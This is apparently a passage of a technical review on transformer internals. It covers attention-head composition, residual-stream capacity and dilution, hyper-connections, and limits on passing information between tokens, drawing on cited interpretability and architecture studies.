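In trained models, most pairs of heads couple much more or much less strongly than chance. Of the connections into later heads' keys in GPT-2 small, 55% are more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% are more than two below. For connections into values, the figures are 25% and 65%. In an untrained model, only 2–3% of pairs fall on either side. The Pythia models, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, develop strong connections within the first thousand steps. Pairs that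 couple less than chance, which Wang calls avoidant, mostly appear later. Training therefore both connects components and separates them, as we might expect if most messages are useful to some components and only interfere with others.

Nearly half of all head pairs couple more than expected by chance, so Wang counts a connection as a link only if it stands out from other trained connections of the same kind that span the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads (under 4%) pass this test. A test for outliers will select a minority almost regardless of how much communication there is, so this percentage is not an estimate of how many heads communicate.

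The links span a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs of heads. The share of pairs with a link rises from about 6% for heads in adjacent layers to about 13% for heads ten or eleven layers apart. This rise doesn't show that distant pairs couple more strongly on average, because each distance has its own standard for what counts as a link.

Some components have far more potential readers than others. Heads in the first two layers mostly write to directions that many later heads read, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly read. The token embedding has the most potential readers. Heads and neurons in every layer read it more than chance would predict, and this tendency grows with depth among neurons. The vectors that mark a token's position have few readers, almost all of them heads in layers 1 and 2.

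A clustering algorithm divided the linked heads into five communities, each containing 19 to 38 heads and spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. The communities are loosely separated, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no more internal links than expected by chance and values near 1 mean almost isolated groups.

One community of 30 heads contains all five of GPT-2 small's main induction heads. Wang tested it on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, where the second half is predictable only by copying. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the improvement in prediction from the first half to the second, while replacing random sets of heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% and the other 25 for 72.9%, so the two groups' contributions partly overlap. The evidence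 is weaker in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and in GPT-Neo, replacing random sets of heads caused most of the same loss.

Wang also searched for directions that many components share. From the ten that heads and embeddings use most, Wang chose the two most specific to position and deleted them from the stream at every layer. This removed 82–96% of the copying ability in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. The result is the strongest sign of a shared channel covered here, but the damage went well beyond copying. In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats, the unit of prediction error, which left them barely able to predict text. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. In Pythia-6.9B, the deleted plane also overlapped heavily with the directions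 of greatest variance, so some of the harm may come from a change in the scale of what every component reads.

### Adjacent layers

If messages often travel across many layers, a layer's output need not be mainly for the next layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how closely adjacent layers align in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They computed each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the state before the layer affect the state after it. They then compared the 64 directions in which one layer's output varies most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. An overlap of 1 would mean the two sets span the same subspace. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.016 in Llama and OLMo, and by 0.025 in Gemma, which has a narrower stream.

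Llama and Gemma both averaged 0.016, and OLMo averaged 0.032. These figures include the part of the state that each layer passes on unchanged. With that part removed, Llama stayed near chance at 0.019, but OLMo rose to 0.060, with values between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. OLMo had no such coupling before training. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the stream works mainly as a shared workspace rather than a pipeline from each layer to the next. They use "workspace" loosely and don't imply the limited capacity that global workspace theory requires.

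Their method could easily miss communication. It ran each layer on a single token, so the heads had no other positions to read from. It also compared only the strongest directions, and the inhibition heads show that an important message can travel along a weaker one. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2025 study by Murdock Aubry and colleagues that found that the leading directions of different layers align in more than 30 models, and that this alignment correlates with benchmark performance. Weak coupling between adjacent layers may therefore depend on the model and the measure.

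### From possible messages to actual ones

Weights give firmer evidence against a connection between two heads than for one. If all of the later head's reading directions are orthogonal to the earlier head's writing directions, no information can pass directly between them on any input. If the directions align, information could pass but might never do so, because the earlier head may be inactive on the relevant inputs, another component may cancel its output, or the later head may attend to other positions.

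Which connections appear strongest also depends on the measure. The composition score gives extra importance to directions with large weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes an alternative that considers only the angles between two subspaces. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures have correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The alternative recovers more of the known name circuit. It also identifies a hub in layer 4, whereas Wang finds most of the broadcasting heads in the first two layers.

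Merullo and colleagues found that a link in the weights may not have a consistent effect when the model runs. Their search of the weights revealed a previously unknown link to the mover head from a head that attends to plausible continuations of the text. When they added that head's signal to the stream, the mover head attended slightly more to those words on average, but the effect was inconsistent across texts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) takes the safer approach of first finding subspaces that change the model's answer when altered, and only then looking for later heads whose weights read them.

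Interventions have the opposite weakness. They can miss messages that the model does use, because a duplicate component may take over when one is removed. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports that models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the same task. In GPT-2 medium, Wang found that removing the five main induction heads reduced copying ability by only 4.7%, while removing the whole community of heads they belong to reduced it by 93.4%.

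*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which messages cause a head to attend where it does on a particular prompt. The method splits the stream into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output into the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. It then removes these fragments from the calculation, most influential first, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that supplied the removed fragments gives a circuit for the whole prompt.

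Most of the identified messages used a single direction. A circuit in GPT-2 small had an average of 154 messages on the John-and-Mary task and 28 on a task about choosing the right pronoun. Deleting some of these messages often changed the model's performance on the John-and-Mary task, even though it barely altered the residual stream. The same pair of heads did not always use the same direction. Across four languages, the model reused many heads but often sent different signals between them. A connection between two heads is therefore better thought of as a set of possible channels than as one fixed channel.

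### How many components read each message?

None of these studies counts how many components respond to each message, which we would need to know to call the stream a broadcast medium in the full sense. Franco and colleagues trace backward from a reader to its sources and stop once they have found enough causes to explain the attention. Their method would therefore return a small circuit even if many other components were reading the same messages.

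Still, the evidence fits many narrow channels in one shared stream better than general broadcast. Most of the messages that researchers have traced between heads occupy only one to three dimensions, and training pushes many pairs of heads further apart than they would be by chance. But the channels are not private to single pairs of heads. Four inhibition heads feed the same mover head, and Merullo and colleagues report that choosing a different mover head makes little difference, so several heads probably read the same signal.

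Only a minority of the residual stream's contents seems to be broadcast. The token embedding is the clearest candidate, followed by the outputs of the earliest heads and perhaps a few directions that carry position. The J-space that Gurnee and colleagues describe may be another. For the embedding and the early heads, the evidence comes mainly from weights, so it shows that many components could read them but not how many do.

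MLPs could change this picture, because a whole MLP layer can respond to every dimension of the stream. A message that only one attention head reads might therefore still affect every later MLP. Franco and colleagues trace only what determines attention, and Wang's experiments on neurons cover only how neurons contribute to copying, which depends mostly on heads.

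## Does the stream run short of room?

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues argued that demand for the residual stream's dimensions should be very high, because far more neurons and head output dimensions write to the stream than it has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 64 output dimensions each (9,216 in total) and twelve MLPs with 3,072 neurons each (36,864 in total). Together they write 46,080 values to the stream, or 60 for each of its 768 dimensions.

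This ratio depends only on the number of layers, so it is not evidence of a shortage. In the standard design, a layer's heads have d dimensions in total and its MLP has 4d neurons, so each layer adds 5d. With twelve layers, the ratio is 60 to 1 whether the stream has 768 dimensions or a million. Larger components may also have more to write, but the count provides no evidence that they do.

The count also treats all these outputs as independent. The 3,072 neurons in an MLP compute their values from the 768 numbers at one position, so they cannot distinguish two inputs that produce the same 768 numbers. Only attention heads bring in information from other positions. An MLP does take up room when it puts information into a form that later components can read, but the ratio doesn't show how much, because it leaves out how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues also found that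 in wide models, the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves the rest free, which is a reason to expect less pressure.

### Erasing earlier outputs

If room were scarce, we might expect components to clear away old contents. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this "memory management". Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they respond to a direction by writing its negative. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and seem to do the same. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these neurons and heads might delete information only under certain conditions.

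Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a width of 512. They measured how much of a component's output b was still present in a later state a with the ratio

(a·b) / |b|²,

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. On 300 samples of training text, the output of one head in the first layer stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer. The attention heads of the third layer then reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the output.

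Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads wrote in that direction because of the first head's output or for unrelated reasons. They subtracted that output from the state that the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to the output they erased.

It is less clear that models erase messages to make room. Janiak and colleagues did not test whether another component reuses the freed directions. A model with plenty of room would also benefit from removing a message that is no longer needed and would otherwise distort the prediction. The finding also covers only one head in one small model.

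Erasure complicates one common way of measuring a component's contribution, which is to multiply its output directly by the unembedding matrix. By this measure, the first-layer head pushed the prediction towards "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. It still seemed to do so when the researchers fed it unrelated text. Later heads cancel most of this apparent contribution.

### A longer vector and smaller shares

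A component can't easily cancel old contents exactly, because it reads a normalised copy of the stream and has no direct measure of the original's size. It is easier to write something larger, so that the old contents make up a smaller share of the stream. This may be what happens in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model in which the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. Many other models show similar growth, although in a few the vector gets shorter over some layers.

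Addition alone should cause some growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers L outputs of length 1 in independent random directions. On average their squared lengths add up, so the sum has a length of about √L. After 100 outputs the length is about 10, and another output of length 1 hardly changes the state. To overwrite it, a component would need an output of length about 10. If components keep enlarging their outputs to match the state's length, the growth becomes exponential.

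Normalisation divides the whole vector by its size, so this growth shrinks the contribution of each earlier output to what later layers read. In GPT-2 XL, an output written at layer 5 has only about a fifth of its original weight in the copy that layer 41 reads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this loss "dilution", a term it takes from the team behind the Kimi language models. An output of a given size also has less effect when a late component adds it, because the sum is already large.

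Shrinking an old output does not by itself lose information. If the stream's growth is predictable, a later component can compensate by learning larger weights for the direction it reads. The harm comes from interference, because the stream's other contents have grown and the old output has not.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that dilution wastes a great deal of computation. They report that nearly half the layers in models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families are less effective than expected. They blame the standard practice of normalising each component's input but not the stream itself, which lets the stream's variance grow exponentially with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of different depths and found that the deeper ones used their layers less well.

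To damp the growth, Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l. Others have had mixed results with this scaling. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), it did not improve three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested models with up to 512 layers. Standard models improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512, while models with the √l scaling got worse beyond 96.

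Even if dilution explains the weak layers, it is not caused by a shortage of dimensions. Late outputs lose influence because they make up a small share of the vector's length, and this would still happen if the vector were ten times as wide.

Fernando and Guitchounts did find a narrowing in dimensions. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to measure how a small change at the bottom of the stream affects its final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the surviving changes effectively spanned about 7 of the 4,096 dimensions. The figure was about 6 in Gemma and 42 in OLMo. OLMo's figure was 326 before training, so training produces most of the narrowing.

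Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output. That conclusion seems too strong. Their effective count weights each direction by its squared strength, so many weaker directions could carry information while adding almost nothing to the count. Their method also measures how sensitive the final state is to the first one, so middle layers could store and use a great deal of information that has little effect on the result.

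### Widening the stream without enlarging the components

A better test is to give the stream more room and see whether the model improves. Normally this changes too much at once, because every matrix that touches the stream has to grow with it. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance avoid the problem by keeping n parallel streams, x₁ to xₙ, each of the ordinary width. At every layer,

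input = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

xᵢ′ = mᵢ₁x₁ + … + mᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ · output

The first line blends the streams into one vector of ordinary width, so the components stay the same size. The second mixes the streams with one another and adds the component's output to each stream at a different strength. The model learns the weights a, b and m, and in the default version it adjusts them for each token. All the streams start as copies of the embedding, and the model adds them together before the unembedding. In a model with about a billion parameters, using four streams increases the parameter count by only 0.03%.

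A second stream could help later components separate what earlier ones wrote. Suppose two components have written the vectors u and v. A single stream contains u + v. Two streams could contain u + v and u, so a later component could subtract the second from the first to get v. This works even if u and v point in the same direction, in which case no component could separate them in a single stream.

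Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, on 500 billion tokens:

| Model | Loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stream | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.0%. They helped more in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With four streams, OLMoE trained 1.8 times faster and gained 6 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 0.2 to 3.9 points on the other six benchmarks.

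These are good results for a change that adds almost no computation, but they don't suggest that the standard stream is badly short of room. Going from the 1B to the 7B model lowers the loss by 0.230, while quadrupling the stream of the 1B model lowers it by about an eighth as much.

Letting the streams mix freely made training unstable at larger scales. When Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, its loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 steps. The mixing matrices of successive layers multiply together, and their product could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. *mHC* (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the mean across streams doesn't change. Multiplying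 two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so these properties hold at any depth. With four streams, training takes 6.7% longer. DeepSeek has since used the method in its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models.

Researchers disagree about which part of hyper-connections matters. In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of this. They concluded that the exchange of information between streams is critical. But *GHC* (2026) reports that a version with no mixing performs about as well as mHC, and that several recent language models use it. Both results could be right, because Xie and colleagues added learned mixing first, and their comparison includes no model with learned reading and writing weights but without learned mixing.

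*xHC* (2026) attributes the levelling-off after four streams to a shortage of new information to write into additional streams. If so, the levelling-off doesn't show that four streams provide all the room a model needs. Under hyper-connections, a component writes the same vector to every stream and varies only its strength. The xHC design enriches what the components write and updates 4 of 16 streams at a time. In an 18-billion-parameter model, it raised the average benchmark score by 4.0 points over mHC. Since xHC changes both the number of streams and their contents, the gain can't be attributed to the extra room alone.

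### An image model under heavier load

A language model only has to produce one prediction at each position, so it can discard most of the details of its input. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise and may not be able to discard as much. Their model divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each patch has 768 numbers, and the stream at each position also has 768 dimensions.

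The researchers trained the model to predict either the clean image or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. Given the noisy input, one can calculate either from the other, but they differ greatly in how much the stream must carry. For clean patches, 8 of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variation. For velocity, the same share requires 668 directions, because noise spreads evenly over all of them. A model that predicts velocity must therefore carry nearly all the detail of its noisy input to the last layer, in the same vector that its components use for their computations. Liang and colleagues call this requirement "residual-stream burden".

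They then gave the model four streams, using mHC, with almost the same number of parameters and amount of computation. They scored the generated images by FID, a measure of how far they differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. They also ran the test on images encoded as features by DINOv2, a pretrained vision model:

| Image format | Target | FID, one stream | FID, four streams |
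|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean image | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Pixels | Velocity | 139.8 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2 features | Clean features | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| DINOv2 features | Velocity | 16.6 | 4.0 |

Extra room helped most with the targets that needed the most room, as we should expect if the stream had been too small. Liang and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the spread of the targets. Zhu and colleagues had seen a much smaller improvement, from 2.36 to 2.18, on a diffusion transformer that works with compressed images.

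Another experiment supports the same explanation, that clean images are easy to carry because they vary mostly in a few directions. Liang and colleagues transformed the pixel patches so that clean images varied equally in all 768 directions. The transformation is reversible, so it removes no information, but the FID for predicting clean images worsened from 10.2 to 133.

The number of directions does not fully explain the results, however. Clean DINOv2 features need 563 directions for 90% of their variation, yet the model with one stream still predicted them well. Velocity needs 651 directions in DINOv2 features and 668 in pixels, but the scores were 16.6 and 139.8 respectively. Perhaps it matters whether later layers can use what the stream has to carry. Features from a vision model may help those layers, while noise only takes up room.

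Giving each of the four streams its own quarter of the patch lowered the FID from 25.4 to 13.2 with no further increase in width. Liang and colleagues also improved the ordinary model without widening it, by adding a direct path from the noisy input to the output, with learned multipliers that depend only on the noise level. This lowered the FID for velocity to 10.0, better than four streams had achieved in either arrangement. The result fits their diagnosis, because the stream no longer has to carry the noise. A bypass can therefore solve the problem with fewer resources than extra width requires.

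### Fetching earlier outputs directly

Several recent designs for language models also provide bypasses. The Kimi team's Attention Residuals replace the running sum with a choice among earlier outputs. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, the input to layer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁,

where v₀ is the embedding, the other v are the outputs of earlier layers, and attention and MLP layers count separately. Each layer has a learned query vector. The dot product of this query with a normalised copy of each earlier output determines the weights α, which are positive and add up to 1. Attention heads choose among tokens in much the same way. Layer 30 can therefore give most of its weight to the output of layer 3, and the input doesn't keep growing as more layers write.

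In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, the last MLP would draw on 24 stored vectors (18,432 numbers in total) instead of the standard design's single vector of 768. It would still receive only one 768-number blend of them at a time. A version that needs less storage divides the layers into blocks and keeps only the sum of each completed block's outputs.

Related designs give layers more flexible access to earlier outputs. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* gives each layer several independent sets of weights over these outputs without adding parameters. In *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026), heads can attend to keys and values from earlier layers as well as from earlier tokens. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) treats direct access to earlier outputs as complementary to widening the stream.

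If these models perform better because their layers can select earlier outputs, the running sum must make some useful information hard to reach. That would be a limitation of the standard stream, but not necessarily a shortage of dimensions. The information could still be in the stream but too diluted or mixed with other information for a component to use.

### More room or easier training?

Zhu and colleagues present hyper-connections as a way to address two familiar problems in deep networks, and they do not attribute their gains to capacity. Normalising before each component makes the states of neighbouring layers very similar, so extra layers add little. Normalising after each component makes the training signal fade on its way back to the early layers. Hyper-connections let the model learn a compromise between the two. In the paper's experiments, the inputs to neighbouring layers were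 less alike than in the standard model, and the spikes in training loss disappeared.

Several of their results favour this explanation over a simple lack of space, because they suggest that extra room does little good unless the components can use it selectively. Two older methods, AltUp and ResiDual, also double the size of the persistent state with little overhead. In OLMo-1B they helped early in training but finished with losses of 2.827 and 2.825, worse than the standard model's 2.811. With the reading and mixing weights frozen at their starting values, the model still had four streams but kept only 0.009 of the 0.030 improvement in loss.

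The failure of the one-stream version might seem to prove the opposite, that learned weights are useless without more room. But one stream allows hardly any useful learning of this kind. If we leave out mixing, the weight that layer l gives to the output of layer i is

a₁(l)b₁(i) + … + aₙ(l)bₙ(i),

where a(l) are the reading weights of layer l and b(i) are the writing weights of layer i. With a single stream, a(l) multiplies the entire input and normalisation removes it again, while b(i) only rescales an output that the component could have rescaled itself. To give two layers different mixtures of the same earlier outputs, a model has to store more than one sum. Room and selective access are therefore hard to separate in this design.

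The learned weights suggest that the model used the room to select among earlier outputs. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much each layer drew on every earlier one in OLMo-1B with four streams. Layers relied mostly on the few layers just before them and on the very first ones, whose outputs most later layers used. The token embedding contributed to nearly every layer except the last, where it would tend to harm next-token prediction. This pattern agrees with the evidence from weights that the embedding and the earliest outputs have the most readers. It also suggests that part of the benefit comes from leaving out contents that are no longer useful.

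The case for a shortage is stronger for the image model, because extra streams helped much more with the more demanding target. But easier training could be part of the explanation even there, since the direct path may both free space in the stream and make a good solution easier to find.

Hyper-connections widen the residual stream, but each component still reads a blend only as wide as a standard stream. Features within that blend interfere as much as they would in a standard stream, so experiments with hyper-connections only partly test whether the stream runs short of room.

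Researchers could test the two explanations by varying width and depth separately. If the stream is short of room, the benefit of extra streams should shrink as each stream gets wider. If the main problem is dilution or a fading training signal, the benefit should grow with the number of layers. In the OLMo models, four streams lowered the loss by 0.030 at 1B and 0.022 at 7B. The larger model is both wider and deeper, so its smaller gain slightly favours a shortage of room, but larger models may also have less to gain from any improvement.

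## How does information pass between tokens, and where is it limited?

Only attention heads move information between the residual streams of different tokens, so information computed at one position can be used at another only if a head attends to the first position and copies it. Even a very wide stream would not help if the heads did this badly, so the movement of information between positions needs to be assessed separately from the stream's width.

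### Finding a source and copying its content

Suppose a head is working at position i, and the score sⱼ is the dot product of its query there with the key at position j. The scores determine the weights and the output:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

output = W(a₁v₁ + … + aᵢvᵢ)

Here vⱼ is the value at position j, and W is the matrix that expands the average to the full width of the stream. With three positions and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the average is almost equal to the first value.

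The queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, and the values determine what information it copies from them. A head can therefore select tokens by one property and copy another, as induction heads do.

Because the weights add up to one, positions compete. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives a bound on how much this matters. If the target's score exceeds the score of each of K other positions by at least Δ, the target receives a weight of at least

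1 / (1 + K·exp(−Δ)).

If a token's attention score is 4 higher than each competitor's, it receives 96% of the head's attention weight when there are two competitors, but only 5% when there are 1,000. To guarantee a weight of 90%, the gap must be 9.1 with 1,000 competitors and 13.7 with 100,000. The required gap grows slowly, but in a long text, a head that can't produce it will mix the target's information with information from the other tokens.

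### The stored past

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values from every layer at every position in the KV cache. Later positions can access any of them, whether one token back or ten thousand. This access is limited by depth. As *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises it, the state at position t and layer ℓ can draw on earlier positions only through their states at layers below ℓ.

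Heads can retrieve information from this store, so the vector at the thousandth token doesn't have to summarise the 999 tokens before it. It has to hold what is useful for predicting the next token, along with anything that heads at later positions will use. Older recurrent networks overwrote a single fixed-size state at every step, so all the information they kept had to fit into it. In a transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, each new token adds 32 states, or about 131,000 numbers, to the past that heads can draw on. This memory grows with the text, and retrieving the right information from it is a harder problem than storing it.

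The model computes the stored states at early positions without access to later tokens. If a question follows a long document, the document's states can't be tailored to the question. Unless those states already contain the answer, later positions must derive it from whatever they can retrieve.

### A model of limited communication

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, turn this difficulty into a mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix. Three functions then have to find the answer:

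- The prefix oracle sees only the prefix and sends a message of a bits. It represents work done at the early positions.
- The attention function sees the suffix and judges the prefix tokens one at a time. It can pass on b of them, and if it selects more, the system has to succeed with any b of those.
- The suffix oracle sees the suffix, the message and the selected tokens, and gives the answer.

All three have unlimited computing power, so only communication limits them. They must succeed wherever the cut falls. A problem is easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if the required amounts grow with input length.

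Looking up the symbol at a given position in a list is easy because the attention function can select that symbol. Checking whether two strings are identical is also easy, and takes one token and one bit. The attention function selects a symbol in the prefix that differs from its counterpart in the suffix, since a single mismatch shows that the strings differ. The one-bit message indicates whether there is a mismatch wholly within the prefix.

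A system can't always decide whether a string of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros if it passes on only a short message about the prefix. A three-bit message, for example, has only eight possible values, so among nine prefixes with different numbers of ones, at least two must produce the same message. For some suffix, the correct answer is "yes" after one of these two prefixes and "no" after the other, but the system can't distinguish them, so it gets one wrong. Attention doesn't help, because the proof constructs prefixes that share many symbols and lets the attention function pass on only shared symbols. For a string of length n, a message of about log₂n bits solves the problem because it can encode the count.

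The number of ones in a string of 1,000 binary digits fits in ten bits. An attention head could easily compute the fraction of ones by weighting all positions equally and copying each digit. The architecture therefore permits a solution, but Schnabel and colleagues hypothesize that trained models have a small "effective bandwidth", meaning that they can accurately pass only a small, constant amount of information between positions.

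To test it, Schnabel and colleagues gave easy and hard problems to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered without reasoning first. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, accuracy dropped quickly as length increased, and at length 200 no model did better than guessing. The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks. Models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also struggled to trace a value through a chain of variable assignments in code, a special case of another hard problem, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

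These results show that the model predicts failures well, but they don't show why the failures happen. Following a path takes many steps, so a transformer might fail at it because it has too few layers. Failures at counting ones are better evidence for a limit on communication, because counting doesn't take many steps. But those failures may also come from training, since predicting ordinary text rarely requires an exact count. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the root cause, and suggest that a low effective bandwidth might even help models generalise.

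### What writing out the steps changes

In the BAPO model, chain of thought, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, removes the barrier. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a system limited to a two-bit message and three attended tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve, if it may write enough intermediate symbols. In their proof, the system simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that changes one symbol at a time. Each step depends on very little information, even if the whole problem requires much more.

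Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove that for three hard problems, including the majority and path problems, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input size. Following a chain of pointers through a list is also hard, but it takes only one token per link, however long the list is.

They then tested GPT-5.2, a 2025 model whose reasoning users can switch off. With reasoning off, its accuracy on all three problems soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, at any level of effort, it was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Asking it to reason in exactly 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words were enough on two of the problems for inputs of size 101. On the majority problem, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step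 in its visible answer, or jumped to a wrong total, so a model may not follow an easy sequence of steps even when one exists.

### Interference between items in the context

Researchers have also tested language models on the N-back task, a memory test from psychology. People taking the test see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They do worse as N grows, and they often wrongly report a match for "lures", letters that match one at a nearby but wrong distance. Language models make the same kinds of mistake, even though every letter is still in their context.

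An early explanation for transformers' limited working memory was that their attention is imprecise. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP on sequences of 24 letters. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter N places back. When N was larger, attention was more spread out and accuracy was lower. But this was only a correlation in a tiny network, and most of their models with more layers or heads scored above 95%.

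Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, while much larger pretrained models still make errors. They attributed the errors to interference between remembered items, which pretrained models represent in an entangled form and have to suppress when irrelevant.

Gong then compared the two explanations in 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Performance was measured by d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, where zero is chance performance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4.

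Misplaced attention doesn't explain most of the real matches that models missed. The five most important heads attended elsewhere in only 16% of these errors at N = 2, and in 7–8% at N = 3 and 4. When models mistook a lure for a match, attention was usually on a neighbouring item, typically the lure. This is what we should expect of heads that search for a repeated letter, and the model then has to detect that the letter is at the wrong distance. A linear probe could do this almost perfectly from the residual stream, so the information was there, but the model made little use of it in its decision. At N = 2, the probe ranked a random match above a random lure essentially every time, whereas the model's own preference did so 63% of the time.

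Interventions supported the same conclusion. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Halving the letter information at every position except the target raised it by 0.60, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, halving the letter information raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided score of 2.42 on the 2-back task. This is strong evidence that the contents of other items disturb the answer, but it isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher has to specify which letter is the target.

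The 20 letters varied along only 19 directions, which the target and the distractors shared. Extra width would not separate the target from the distractors unless the model also learned to write the target's letter along different directions. This limit resembles the crowded three-dimensional channel that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where most of the stream's other dimensions did not relieve the crowding either.

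Other tests find related limits:

- Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, listed pairs of names and tasks, added distracting text and asked for the task that went with one name. They recorded the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, it ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure.
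- Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a series of updates to the same items and asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell towards zero roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of outdated values.
- *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 leading models could repeat a list of digits almost perfectly but failed badly when they had to reverse it. The benchmark therefore suggests that the difficulty lies in manipulating the list, not storing it.

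Larger models do better on some of these tests but not all. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's more detailed measurements of 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of parameter count. In the broader test, though, the capacity of the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports a similar split. Parameter count explained 49% of the variation in how well models resisted interference from newer items when recalling older ones, but only 6% when they recalled newer items despite interference from older ones. A model's maximum context length made no difference to either.

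### How many bits can each route carry?

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. We can compare this with the internal routes in a model of width 4,096 that has 32 layers, heads of 128 dimensions and 16 bits per number:

| Route | Nominal maximum in bits |
|---|---|
| One sampled token | 17 |
| The output of one head at one position | 2,048 |
| One state of the residual stream | 65,536 |
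| The states at one position across all 32 layers | 2.1 million |

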